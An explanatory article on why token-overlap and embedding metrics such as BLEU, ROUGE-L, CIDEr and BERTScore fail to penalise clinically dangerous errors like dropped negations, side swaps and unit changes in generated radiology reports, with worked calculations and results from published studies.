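# Why token-level similarity metrics miss the errors that matter most in generated text

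## How a generated report is scored against a human one

Programs that translate or summarise text, or describe images, produce far more text than people can check, so developers score most of it automatically. Usually, a program called a metric compares the generated text with one that a person wrote for the same input, and gives a number for how similar they are. The oldest metrics, which also take the least computation, work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some count the tokens that the two texts share, and others compare numerical representations of them. This kind of similarity is a fair guide to quality when every word matters about equally, but in medical writing some words matter far more than others. "Pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" differ by one word, but only the first might send a patient for an emergency chest drain. Researchers have measured the problem most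 closely in radiology.

### The report and the systems that draft it

A radiology report tells the doctor who ordered a scan what the radiologist saw on it. It normally gives the clinical indication, or reason for the scan, such as "rule out pulmonary embolism" (a clot in the arteries of the lung). The findings section describes what the image shows, both normal and abnormal, and the impression draws a conclusion. Yang, Liu and colleagues argue in *RadSEM* (2026) that an impression may depend on the patient's history, earlier results and the referring doctor's question, so a program cannot always recover it from the image. Perhaps for this reason, most comparisons of systems use only the findings. In *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), Jeong, Li and colleagues counted 29 models on the findings leaderboard of ReXrank, a public ranking, and nine on its leaderboard for findings and impression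 together.

A report-generation system takes the image, often with the indication and sometimes with earlier scans, and drafts a report. It learns from archives that pair images with radiologists' reports. One widely used archive, MIMIC-CXR, holds 377,110 chest X-rays from 227,835 examinations, according to *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). These systems are meant to ease radiologists' workload. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2003 and 2016 the use of non-invasive imaging in the United States rose by 85% among people on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, while the number of practising radiologists rose by 13%.

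The same shortage makes it hard to check the drafts. Jeong and colleagues compared nine systems, and their largest test set contains 10,000 examinations, so that set alone yields up to 90,000 drafts. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists read each of 300 reports, which was enough for a new benchmark. A developer cannot wait for 90,000 readings to find out whether a change to a model helped.

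### What the metric compares

The metrics compare a candidate report with a reference report written by a radiologist. The candidate is either a system's output or, in many experiments, a report that a researcher has deliberately altered. Most of these metrics use only the two texts, so they penalize a candidate for mentioning something that is on the image but that the radiologist left out.

References also contain mistakes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, examined 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, all of which senior radiologists had already routinely reviewed. They found that 4,431 of the reports, or 4.6%, had at least one error that a reader could spot from the text alone. The figure excludes anything the radiologist missed on the image. Some studies allow for errors in the references by checking them against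 the images. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists looked at the images from 97 examinations and judged the original human findings by the same rules as the generated ones.

Clinicians act on findings, not tokens. Corbière and colleagues define a finding as "the smallest unit of a report to which a clinical consequence can attach". "Small left pleural effusion" and "no pneumothorax" are each one finding. (A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung; a pleural effusion is fluid in the same space.) The second example is a negative. Reports contain many negatives, and many of them are routine. A pertinent negative is one that answers the clinical question, such as "no pulmonary embolism" on a scan for a suspected clot in the lung. Corbière and colleagues put the omission of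 that sentence in their most urgent category. They treat a negative that answers no clinical question as routine.

A clinically significant error is one that experts judge would change the patient's treatment or follow-up. Such errors can't be identified from the wording alone. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes shortening "left upper lobe nodule" to "pulmonary nodule" as significant, because the reader no longer knows where to look. It classes changing "hepatic lesion in segment 7" to "right hepatic lobe lesion" as harmless, although this also makes the location less precise.

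### Small edits and large ones

This invented reference report has 18 words: "No pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion. 5 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. Heart size is normal." The first three edits below each affect one word. The last rewrites the whole report as "Pleural spaces free of air, minor fluid on the left. RUL nodule, 0.5 cm. Cardiac silhouette not enlarged" (RUL stands for right upper lobe).

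| Edit | Reference words that remain | Clinical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "No" | 17 of 18 | Reports a collapsed or collapsing lung in a patient who has none |
| Change "left" to "right" | 17 of 18 | Puts the fluid, and perhaps the drain, on the wrong side |
| Change "mm" to "cm" | 17 of 18 | Turns a tiny nodule into a large mass that suggests cancer |
| Rewrite everything | 4 of 18 | None |

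These edits are realistic. The list of error types that Wang and colleagues used for human reports includes "5 mm" recorded as "5 cm" and a right tibial fracture recorded as left. Recording the wrong side can lead to surgery on the wrong part of the body, and *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* cites the removal of a patient's only working kidney as a possible result.

Token-level metrics are also weak at detecting changes of direction. Yang and colleagues list swapping "decreased" and "increased", along with changes in negation and side, as changes that can invert a finding. Medical prefixes can do the same with a difference of only a couple of letters. On a CT scan of the head, a hypodense area is darker than its surroundings and a hyperdense one is brighter. In a patient with signs of a stroke, the dark area may be tissue that has lost its blood supply and the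 bright one may be fresh bleeding. The clot-dissolving drug used to treat the lost blood supply can kill a patient who is bleeding.

Jeong and colleagues tested whether rewording a report is clinically harmless. They had a language model rewrite real reference reports in up to 12 ways, for instance by replacing "cardiomegaly" with "enlarged cardiac silhouette", or explicit denials of pneumothorax and effusion with "pleura appear normal". A panel of 13 radiologists then reviewed 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports, and found a difference that could lead to another clinical decision in only six. Radiologists vary this much in how they say the same thing, so a metric has to allow for it.

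### Ranking systems and judging one report

Most published scores serve to rank systems. The developer scores every candidate in a test set, takes the average and sets it beside the average of a rival system. Some metrics pool their counts over the whole set instead. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) does this for BLEU but averages ROUGE over reports. (Both metrics count words or word sequences that the candidate shares with the reference.)

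An average score can hide a dangerous error in a single report. If one report in a thousand falls from 0.9 to 0 because it misses a pneumothorax, the average drops by 0.0009, which no reader of a results table would notice. This may be tolerable for comparing systems, since a system that makes such errors often will still rank lower, provided that the metric penalises them at all. A hospital deciding whether one draft is safe needs a much stricter metric, one that gives the draft a low score if it contains a dangerous error and a high score if it is merely phrased differently. A new patient also has no reference report until a radiologist writes one, so these scores can be used to audit single reports afterwards, but not to clear a draft before anyone has read the scan.

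An example from Jeong and colleagues shows how unstable a single score can be. A generated report missed a small healed scar in the left lung but correctly reported no other abnormality of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. On GREEN, a metric in which a language model counts errors, the report scored 0.833 against the original reference and 0 against a shorter reference with the same clinical content.

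Rankings are more stable, though not completely. On MIMIC-CXR, Jeong and colleagues ranked nine systems by RadCliQ-v1, a composite of several simpler metrics. When they condensed the normal findings in the references, Libra fell from first to second and CheXOne rose from third to first, although neither system's output had changed.

### Testing the metric itself

Researchers check a metric against a better measure, the errors counted by a group of radiologists who read each candidate report beside its reference. They then test whether the metric ranks the reports in the same order as the radiologists do. They usually measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which runs from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

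Four candidates for the invented reference illustrate how a radiologist's ranking differs from one based on word overlap. Candidate A is the complete rewording. B deletes "No". C does the same and moves the effusion to the right. D makes both of those changes and turns "mm" into "cm". A radiologist would count zero, one, two and three significant errors, which ranks the candidates A, B, C, D from best to worst. Counting the reference words that remain gives 17 for B, 16 for C, 15 for D and 4 for A, which ranks them B, C, D, A.

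Four reports form six pairs. A pair is concordant if both orders favour the same report and discordant if they favour different ones. The two orders agree on B and C, on B and D, and on C and D. They disagree on all three pairs that include A. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of pairs:

tau = (3 - 3) / 6 = 0

A metric that ranks the three damaged reports perfectly but puts the only safe one last therefore does no better than a random order would on average. If A moved up to second place, only the pair A and B would be discordant, and tau would be (5 - 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Even with that fairly high tau, the metric would still rank a report with a false pneumothorax above one with no errors. Tau gives every pair the same weight, however harmful a mistake about that pair would be.

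Radiologists often count the same number of errors in two reports, so most studies use a variant, tau-b, that allows for ties. It divides by the square root of the number of pairs untied in one order times the number untied in the other. If the radiologist had found one significant error each in B and C, that pair would drop out of the count, and tau-b would be (2 - 3) / √(5 × 6), or about -0.18.

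A metric's measured agreement with radiologists also depends on which reports are compared. Xu and colleagues collected 624 candidate reports, three for each of 208 references, and compared metric scores with radiologists' counts of significant errors. A good metric has a negative tau here, since higher scores should go with fewer errors. When all the candidates were pooled, BLEU had a tau of 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. When only candidates for the same reference were compared, its tau was -0.15, a weak but real relation. BLEU therefore seems to be of some use for comparing drafts for one patient, but not for comparing reports across patients, whose references differ in length and style. Given these results, it would make little sense to set a fixed BLEU score above which a report counts as safe.

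Other tests use planted errors instead of error counts. Yang and colleagues took 599 sentences, each with one rewording that kept the meaning and one that reversed it. BLEU-4, the version that counts sequences of up to four words, scored the correct rewording higher 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Lu and colleagues tested BLEU on 400 pairs of reports, half with a significant error and half with a harmless variation. At the cut-off that best balanced the two halves, BLEU classified only 19% of each correctly. A result so far below 50% means that BLEU mostly gave higher scores to the reports with significant errors than to those with harmless variations.

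Developers still report these scores. Xu and colleagues described BLEU and ROUGE in 2025 as among the most common metrics of their kind in the field, and papers from 2026 support this. *ViBMR* (2026), on brain scans with Vietnamese reports, uses both, together with a score for clinical labels. *RL-ACRGNet* (2026) bases its claim to beat earlier systems on BLEU, ROUGE and a related metric, METEOR, but on one dataset its gains over a baseline in BLEU and METEOR are all below 0.5%. Not all studies use them. In *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026) found BLEU or ROUGE in four of 13 studies from 2020 to 2024, though several of those studies did not generate reports at all. *DiffVP* (2026), which generates reports from CT scans, gives BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE scores even though it warns that reports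 with opposite diagnostic meanings may score similarly.

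## BLEU and ROUGE on a missed pneumothorax

BLEU and ROUGE take only a few lines of arithmetic, so we can calculate by hand how a score changes when a report loses the word "no". Both metrics are older than radiology report generation. BLEU was developed to evaluate machine translation, and ROUGE to evaluate summaries.

### BLEU step by step

In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed a cheap substitute for human judges of translations, who could take months over one evaluation. BLEU measures how much of the candidate also occurs in the reference, first for single words and then for longer n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length, the precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that match:

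p_n = matching n-grams in the candidate / all n-grams in the candidate

A system could inflate this figure by repeating a common word. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, the candidate is "the" repeated seven times and the reference is "The cat is on the mat." Every word of the candidate occurs in the reference, so the precision would be 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that an n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice, which lowers the precision to 2/7.

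BLEU then combines the precisions for all n-gram lengths from 1 to N, where N is usually 4. It uses the geometric mean, the N-th root of their product, rather than an ordinary average because long n-grams match far less often than single words. If any precision is zero, the whole score is zero. Papineni and colleagues called this harsh but expected it to be extremely rare, because they pooled the counts over a whole test set.

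Precision alone would also give full marks to a candidate that consisted only of the words "of the", as long as the reference contained that phrase. The last step is therefore a brevity penalty (BP) for candidates shorter than the reference. With c for the length of the candidate and r for the length of the reference, both in words:

BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise exp(1 - r/c)

BLEU-N = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_N)^(1/N)

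Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU to match human judgment only on average over a test set, and they expected the two to differ often on individual sentences. They reasoned that differences of style cancel out when the score is averaged over many sentences by several translators.

### ROUGE-L step by step

ROUGE is a family of metrics, and the version called ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the two texts. This is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the number of words in the candidate gives the precision P, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives the recall R. F1 combines the two:

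F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Some programs give recall more weight than precision, which shifts the result slightly.

### Deleting "no"

The reference in this example is the 11-word sentence "the heart is normal in size and there is no pneumothorax". One candidate repeats it without "no", which makes it false. Another, "cardiac silhouette within normal limits without pneumothorax", is reworded but correct.

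All ten words of the false candidate occur in the reference, and so do eight of its nine word pairs, all except "is pneumothorax". The candidate is one word shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is exp(1 - 11/10), or about 0.905. BLEU-2, which uses single words and pairs, is then 0.905 × √(1 × 8/9), or 0.85. For ROUGE-L, the longest common subsequence is the entire candidate.

The reworded candidate shares only "normal" and "pneumothorax" with the reference. None of its pairs match, and that alone makes its BLEU-2 zero.

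| | False candidate | Reworded candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 10 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| Matching word pairs | 8 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.905 | 0.565 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.85 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 10/10 | 2/7 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 10/11 | 2/11 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.95 | 0.22 |

The deletion lowers the score even less in a longer report. If "no" disappears from the middle of a 100-word report that otherwise matches the reference, BLEU-4 is still about 0.97.

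*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), in which Harrison.ai describes its own report-drafting model, gives an example of a correct answer that scored zero on both BLEU and ROUGE-L. The answer was "Cervical spondylosis" (wear of the joints and discs in the neck). A ROUGE-L of zero means that the answer and the reference had no words in common.

### A report that misses the pneumothorax

Pino, Parra and colleagues give an example of the opposite mistake, denying a pneumothorax that is there, in *Clinically Correct Report Generation from Chest X-rays using Templates* (2021). They scored three candidates against the reference "Heart size is mildly enlarged. Small right pneumothorax is seen." Their BLEU is the average of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4. The F1 in the last column measures how well the abnormalities in the candidate match those in the reference. It is computed with the CheXpert labeler, a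 rule-based program that detects 13 kinds of abnormality in a report.

| Candidate | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heart size is normal. No pneumothorax is seen." | 0.493 | 0.715 | 0 |
| "The cardiac silhouette is enlarged. No pneumothorax." | 0.146 | 0.464 | 0.5 |
| "Mild cardiomegaly. Pneumothorax on right lung." | 0.075 | 0.289 | 1 |

Both overlap metrics rank the three candidates in exactly the wrong order. The published figures can be reproduced only if full stops count as tokens. The correct report then matches the reference on just four tokens: "pneumothorax", "right" and two full stops. It has no matching pair of consecutive tokens, so its BLEU-2, BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 are all zero, and the 0.075 is a quarter of its BLEU-1.

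### One healthy report for every patient

A made-up example can show only that such a failure is possible. Pino and colleagues tested whether it matters on real data, using IU X-ray, a public collection of 3,955 chest X-ray reports. They wrote one report describing a healthy patient, built from common sentences in the collection, and used it for every patient in the test set. They compared it with their own system, in which an image classifier decides whether each of 13 abnormalities is present and a program inserts a fixed sentence for each decision.

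| Report | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same healthy report for everyone | 0.297 | 0.366 | 0.038 |
| Random report from another patient | 0.202 | 0.284 | 0.066 |
| Classifier, one sentence per abnormality | 0.167 | 0.282 | 0.239 |
| Classifier, grouped sentences | 0.273 | 0.352 | 0.239 |

The healthy report had the highest BLEU of the four. Even a random report from another patient scored higher than the classifier's report, which had one sentence per abnormality. We can also estimate from the label scores roughly how often the healthy report was wrong. The scores are averages over 14 labels, the 13 abnormalities and "no finding". The healthy report can be right only about "no finding", so multiplying its average precision of 0.026 by 14 gives its precision on that label, 0.36. About 36% of the test patients therefore had no abnormality, according to the labeler, and for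 the rest the healthy report missed whatever the radiologist had found.

The last two rows of the table differ only in wording. Where the classifier found no lung abnormality, Pino and colleagues replaced the separate denials with radiologists' usual phrase, "The lungs are clear". BLEU rose from 0.167 to 0.273, although the system's 13 decisions about each patient had not changed. A developer who looked only at BLEU would think the system had improved greatly.

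On the much larger MIMIC-CXR archive, the healthy report had a BLEU of 0.137, compared with 0.080 and 0.094 for the two versions of the classifier system. It also beat two neural networks that Pino and colleagues trained to write reports word by word. But four published systems scored between 0.184 and 0.257 on the same archive, so a system can outscore a stock report there, at least if it learns to imitate the archive's style.

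The label F1 is not neutral in this comparison, because Pino and colleagues trained their classifier to predict the same labels that the F1 is computed from. They acknowledged that, as far as they knew, nobody had validated the labels with clinicians. The labels also leave out the size and position of an abnormality. These flaws don't make the healthy report any better, since its author never looked at the images. Researchers were still using normal templates to test metrics in 2026.

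### Why the errors cost so little

The simplest reason is that both metrics count every token equally. In the worked example, deleting "and" preserves the sentence's meaning but gives the same BLEU-2 (0.85) and ROUGE-L (0.95) as deleting "no". *RadSight* (2026), which presents a model for interpreting radiology images, cites this as a reason for excluding BLEU and ROUGE from its evaluation.

*Beyond Fluency* (Palau, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores fell when reports of lower-spine MRI scans were reworded and when their negations were reversed. Replacing words with synonyms lowered BLEU by 14.2%. Reversing negations lowered the score by only 6.6%, but the paper does not name the metric for this figure, and the accompanying plot shows BERTScore, an embedding similarity. The two figures may therefore come from different metrics. The synonyms are also doubtful. The paper treats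 changing "disc bulge" to "disc protrusion" as harmless, but in standard usage a protrusion is a type of herniation and a bulge is not. The 14.2% drop is therefore evidence that BLEU falls when words change, but weaker evidence that it falls when the meaning stays the same.

Another cause is that many reports consist mostly of normal statements. Yang and colleagues split an example chest X-ray report into 21 statements, 15 of them normal and six abnormal. Normal statements also vary less from patient to patient, so a system can match many of them without looking at the image. Averaging over a large test set evens out accidents of style, as Papineni and colleagues intended, but it does not remove this advantage, because a stock healthy report gets it on nearly every patient.

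The scores also contain no representation of what a sentence asserts. A negation has a scope, meaning the part of the sentence that it applies to. In "no consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax", the one word "no" applies to three findings, and deleting it reverses all three for the price of one token. Moving a negation can cost nothing at all. If the reference is "small effusion and no pneumothorax" and the candidate is "no effusion and small pneumothorax", BLEU-1 is a perfect 1, because the words are the same. The word pairs do differ, and BLEU-2 falls to 0.5. But BLEU-2 falls because the order has changed, and it would also fall for "no pneumothorax and small effusion", which is correct. (In that case it would be about 0.71.)

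### More references

Much of the trouble comes from comparing a report with only one possible wording, so an obvious repair is to collect several references for each image. BLEU supports this by letting an n-gram match any of the references and basing the brevity penalty on the reference closest in length. Extra references raise the scores of good texts. In Papineni and colleagues' test, a human translator scored 0.2571 with two references and 0.3468 with four.

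*CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) tested the effect of adding references on one-sentence image captions, with up to 100 references for each of 50 images. People picked which of two captions was closer to the references, and the study measured how often each metric gave that caption the higher score. For ROUGE-1, which counts single words, agreement rose from 0.63 with one reference to 0.77 with five, but BLEU-1 got worse as references were added. The paper explains that BLEU uses the best match among the references, so each added reference makes a candidate more likely to match a poor one.

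In radiology, adding a second reference can also raise the score of a false report. Suppose a second radiologist writes of the healthy patient from the worked example, "the cardiac silhouette is not enlarged nor is pneumothorax seen". The reworded candidate now has a matching pair, "cardiac silhouette", and its BLEU-2 rises from 0 to 0.20. But the new reference also contains "is pneumothorax", the only pair that the false candidate had not matched. The new reference and the false candidate are both ten words long, so the brevity penalty disappears. The false candidate's BLEU-2 rises from 0.85 to a perfect 1.00, even though both references are true.

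Adding more references could not bring that score back down, because BLEU cannot count evidence against an n-gram that has already matched. More references would also be expensive. Vedantam and colleagues could pay online workers to write captions of about nine words each, but a developer who wanted five references for each of 10,000 X-rays would need 40,000 additional reports from radiologists.

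### Longer n-grams

In the worked example, going from BLEU-2 to BLEU-4 lowers the false candidate's score only from 0.85 to 0.82, although longer n-grams should in principle make the metric more sensitive to a missing "no" because they include more of the words around it. Under BLEU-4, deleting "and" instead of "no" gives a score of 0.71, so the harmless deletion is penalized more than the dangerous one. Only one four-word sequence spans the gap left by "no", the second-last word, while more span the gap left by "and" in the middle of the sentence.

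In a larger test, Yang and colleagues took 2,448 real reports and produced five versions of each. The first only reworded the report. The next three changed one, two and then all of the abnormal statements to normal ones, and the fifth inverted every statement, normal or abnormal. The team also swapped in synonyms in every version so that the amount of rewording would not reveal the order. A good metric should score each version lower than the one before.

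| Metric | Kendall's tau-b with the intended order | Reports with all five versions in order |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.555 | 7.7% |
| BLEU-2 | 0.551 | 10.7% |
| BLEU-3 | 0.482 | 9.0% |
| BLEU-4 | 0.419 | 8.0% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 2.5% |
| CIDEr | 0.267 | 4.9% |

Agreement with the intended order falls as the n-grams get longer. The figures for BLEU are not terrible, because a report with many altered statements usually shares fewer words with the original. The metrics are especially unreliable on the worst version, in which every statement is inverted. Inversion restores words for abnormalities that the all-normal version had lost, which can increase overlap with the reference even though the report now contradicts it throughout. Yang and colleagues designed the test around the kind of error that their own metric targets, so its tau-b of 0.957 somewhat overstates its performance, but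 that doesn't explain why BLEU-4 does worse than BLEU-1.

### More weight for rare words

CIDEr, the metric in the last row, is an attempt to stop common words from dominating the score. Vedantam and colleagues first reduce words to their stems. They then give each n-gram a weight that grows with its frequency in the text and shrinks with the number of images that have it in their references:

weight = (share of the text's n-grams) × log(number of images / number of images with this n-gram)

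The weights of all the n-grams in a text form a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. CIDEr takes the cosine of the angle between the candidate's vector and each reference's vector, then averages over the references. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. CIDEr repeats this for n-grams of one, two, three and four words and averages the four results. It worked well on captions, agreeing with people's choices 84% of the time on both of the CIDEr paper's datasets when given 48 references.

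"No" is one of the most common words in radiology reports. If it occurs in 950 of 1,000 reports, the logarithm in its weight is about 0.05. For a word that occurs in 20 reports, the logarithm is about 3.9, or 76 times as large. If "no" occurs in every report, its weight is zero, and deleting it from the worked example leaves the single-word part of CIDEr at exactly 1. The scores for longer n-grams do fall, because "is pneumothorax" is rare enough to get a large weight and doesn't appear in the reference. But they also fall when a report says something true in an unusual way.

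The weighting should work better against stock reports because it discounts common phrases, but Pino and colleagues' results support this only in part. They used CIDEr-D, a variant that Vedantam and colleagues designed to be harder to game. On MIMIC-CXR, the healthy report scored 0.059, well below the 0.238 of the classifier with grouped sentences. On IU X-ray, however, the healthy report scored 0.307, higher than the classifier with either grouped sentences (0.249) or one sentence per abnormality (0.030).

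Length probably explains much of that last figure. CIDEr-D multiplies each comparison by exp(-d²/72), where d is the difference in word count between the candidate and the reference. Vedantam and colleagues chose this penalty for short captions, and a difference of ten words removes three quarters of the score. In an example from Pino and colleagues, the classifier's report has 47 words and the radiologist's has 21, so the penalty would reduce the score to less than a ten-thousandth of its value, however accurate the report was. Grouping the sentences made the reports shorter and more conventional, and CIDEr-D rose about eightfold although the classifier's findings had not changed.

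## BERTScore on reports with planted errors

BLEU and ROUGE give no credit for "enlarged cardiac silhouette" when the reference has "cardiomegaly". Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) proposed BERTScore, a metric that can match words with similar meanings. In their example, BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" against the reference "people like foreign cars". BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words instead of their spelling, so "imported" can match "foreign", but "left" can also match "right".

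### How BERTScore compares two texts

A language model, originally BERT, first splits both texts into tokens and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The embeddings are contextual, meaning they depend on the surrounding words. "Discharge" gets one embedding in "discharge home tomorrow" and a different one in "purulent discharge".

BERTScore then computes a table of cosine similarities between every reference token and every candidate token. It greedily matches each token to the most similar token in the other text, so several tokens can share the same match.

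recall = average, over the reference tokens, of the highest cosine with any candidate token

precision = average, over the candidate tokens, of the highest cosine with any reference token

F1 combines the two as in ROUGE-L. Suppose that the reference is "no pneumothorax seen", the candidate is "pneumothorax seen", and the cosines are as follows. (The numbers are invented, and a real model would split "pneumothorax" into several pieces.)

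| Reference token | Cosine with "pneumothorax" | Cosine with "seen" |
|---|---|---|
| no | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| pneumothorax | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| seen | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Recall is the average of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95, which is 0.82. Precision is the average of 0.90 and 0.95, which is 0.93, and F1 is 0.87. The missing "no" directly lowers only one of the five similarity scores. In a 100-token report where the other 99 tokens match at 0.99, recall would be 0.986.

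Even that probably overstates the penalty. If the candidate drops the "no" from "no pneumothorax" but also contains "no effusion", the reference's "no" can match the remaining one, perhaps at a cosine above 0.9. Similarly, if an error changes "left" to "right", the reference's "left" can match another "left" elsewhere in the candidate.

BERTScore can optionally give rare tokens more weight, as CIDEr does, but this makes a common word like "no" count for even less. Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting did not consistently help on translations and left it off for most of their experiments.

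### Why the scores are so close together

Cosines can range from -1 to 1, but BERTScore's values usually fall in a narrow band near the top. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this comes from the way the model arranges its embeddings, which leaves even unrelated texts pointing in fairly similar directions. They offer a correction to make the scores easier to read. It uses a baseline b, the average score of a million pairs of random sentences:

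rescaled score = (score - b) / (1 - b)

Baseline rescaling changes one English-to-German translation system's BERTScore from 0.867 to 0.656, which implies a baseline of about 0.61. It spreads the scores out but keeps candidates in the same order, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking.

*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, in which Harrison.ai argues for its own scoring method, gives examples of uncorrected BERTScores. The correct answer "Cervical spondylosis", which got zero from BLEU and ROUGE-L, scored 0.819. "Cannot be determined from this image", given instead of a description of a fractured shoulder, also scored 0.819. On one chest X-ray, a report that a clinician would accept scored 0.855, and one that wrongly denied a pleural effusion scored 0.843. But the acceptable report, written by Harrison.ai's own system, put effusions on both sides when the reference had one only on the right.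 Harrison.ai also chose the examples, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

### Why opposite findings get similar embeddings

BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them, so words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar embeddings. "Left" and "right" fit equally well into "small ___ pleural effusion". *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) makes the same point about "great" and "terrible". In its tests on translations of emotional text, the average scores for one critical error and one non-critical error differed by at most three points on each metric.

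Negation is a slightly different problem, because the word for the finding stays and only its context changes. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) cites an experiment in which BERT had to fill in the category a thing belongs to, as in "a robin is a ___". It predicted the same kind of word when "is a" was changed to "is not a".

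It doesn't follow that embeddings contain no trace of the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) tested this on models that embed both images and text, by subtracting the embedding of "X" from that of "not X". The difference was 31% as long as the embedding itself and pointed in a similar direction for different concepts. But if two embeddings have equal length and differ by that much, the cosine between them is still

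1 - 0.31² / 2 = 0.95

The cosine reflects every way two texts agree or differ, and most of these concern the topic. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the pair "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which share a topic but contradict each other. In a longer text, a negation can fail to lower the cosine at all. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) used a model that gives each sentence a single embedding to compare two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one with "may" and the other with "may very well". Their cosine was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when one of them was negated.

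Part of the problem may be measuring similarity at all, since two long reports that disagree only about a pneumothorax are similar. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) tested four fairly small language models by having them rate the similarity of two reports out of 10. Even the best, LLaMA 3.1, tended to give too high a score to reports that differed by one negation.

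Training can make embeddings more sensitive to errors, at least to the kinds it includes. Anschütz and colleagues trained an existing sentence-embedding model on tens of thousands of pairs, half of them negations and half paraphrases. On a benchmark of damaged translations, the model's sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65, on a scale where an unrelated translation scores about 1. Its sensitivity to changed numbers rose only from 0.01 to 0.02, and its sensitivity to replaced names fell from 0.12 to 0.04.

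In *QureRadEmbed*, Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) at the radiology company Qure.ai included more kinds of error. They first tested whether a general embedding model, given three descriptions, placed the first closer to the one that matched it clinically than to the other. It did so 52% of the time when the difference was in size and 66% when it was in side of the body, where guessing would give 50%. Their own model, trained on reports with controlled changes, ordered 99.6% of such sets correctly, averaged over ten attributes. The test descriptions were new, but they came from the same artificial process as the training descriptions. Language models that count errors still did better than their model on several tests of subtle mistakes.

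### Numbers and names

Changing "5 mm" to "5 cm" replaces one unit with another that occurs in nearly the same contexts. Changing the number itself is no easier to detect. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *FinNuE* that BERTScore gave 0.97 to two sentences reporting revenue increases of 2% and 20%. It also scored "4%" closer to "40%" (0.976) than to "3.56%" (0.964). They explain that the model splits 3.56 into separate tokens, so it has no single embedding for the quantity. Greedy matching then pairs "4" with "40". The extra tokens in "3.56" may also lower the score because the other sentence has nothing to match them.

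The larger test checked whether BERTScore gave a higher score to whichever of two altered sentences had a number closer to the original. It did so 92% of the time for random changes but only 83% for specific kinds of change, such as adding a zero or shifting a date. A version of BERT trained on financial documents did about equally well. Accuracy fell to 48% when the two alterations came from different sentences, but this last test was partly unfair because it measured absolute distance, so changing 1,000 to 1,010 counted as a bigger error than changing 2 to 9.

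Zhang and colleagues reported similar failures in an appendix to their original paper. They ranked 560 pairs of translations and references from most to least similar, once by human judgment and once by BERTScore. One translation said that poor English kept people out of the job market, where it should have said poor German. Human judges ranked it 558th, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. BERTScore also put a correct conversion of "5ft 11in" to "1,80 metres" at 551st, while the judges ranked it 124th.

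Later work found the same weakness. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) searched for changes to texts that kept BERTScore high, and many of those it found altered numbers, dates or pronouns. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that COMET, a translation metric that also uses embeddings, was not sensitive enough to numbers and names. Further training on artificial examples did not fully fix the problem.

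### Reworded and falsified CT reports

*CT-FineBench* (Yuan, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested both harmless and harmful changes to CT reports from two public collections, CT-RATE for the chest and Merlin for the abdomen. A language model reworded each reference report as much as possible while keeping every clinical detail. It also wrote a false version of each report that stayed close to the original wording but changed as many details as possible, such as the size, position or density of a lesion. The model was told not to change whether a finding was present, so the false versions contain no false pneumothorax or missed tumour.

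A good metric should give the reworded reports nearly full marks and the false ones much less. All scores below are out of 100.

| Metric | CT-RATE, reworded | CT-RATE, false details | Merlin, reworded | Merlin, false details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 28.0 | 70.0 | 29.8 | 60.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 34.3 | 75.3 | 42.3 | 70.1 |
| BERTScore | 89.5 | 95.0 | 88.2 | 93.3 |
| RadGraph F1 | 22.2 | 42.9 | 53.3 | 63.4 |
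| RaTEScore | 77.3 | 76.2 | 81.2 | 80.0 |
| GREEN | 56.1 | 19.2 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| CT-FineBench | 74.5 | 39.1 | 86.9 | 45.6 |

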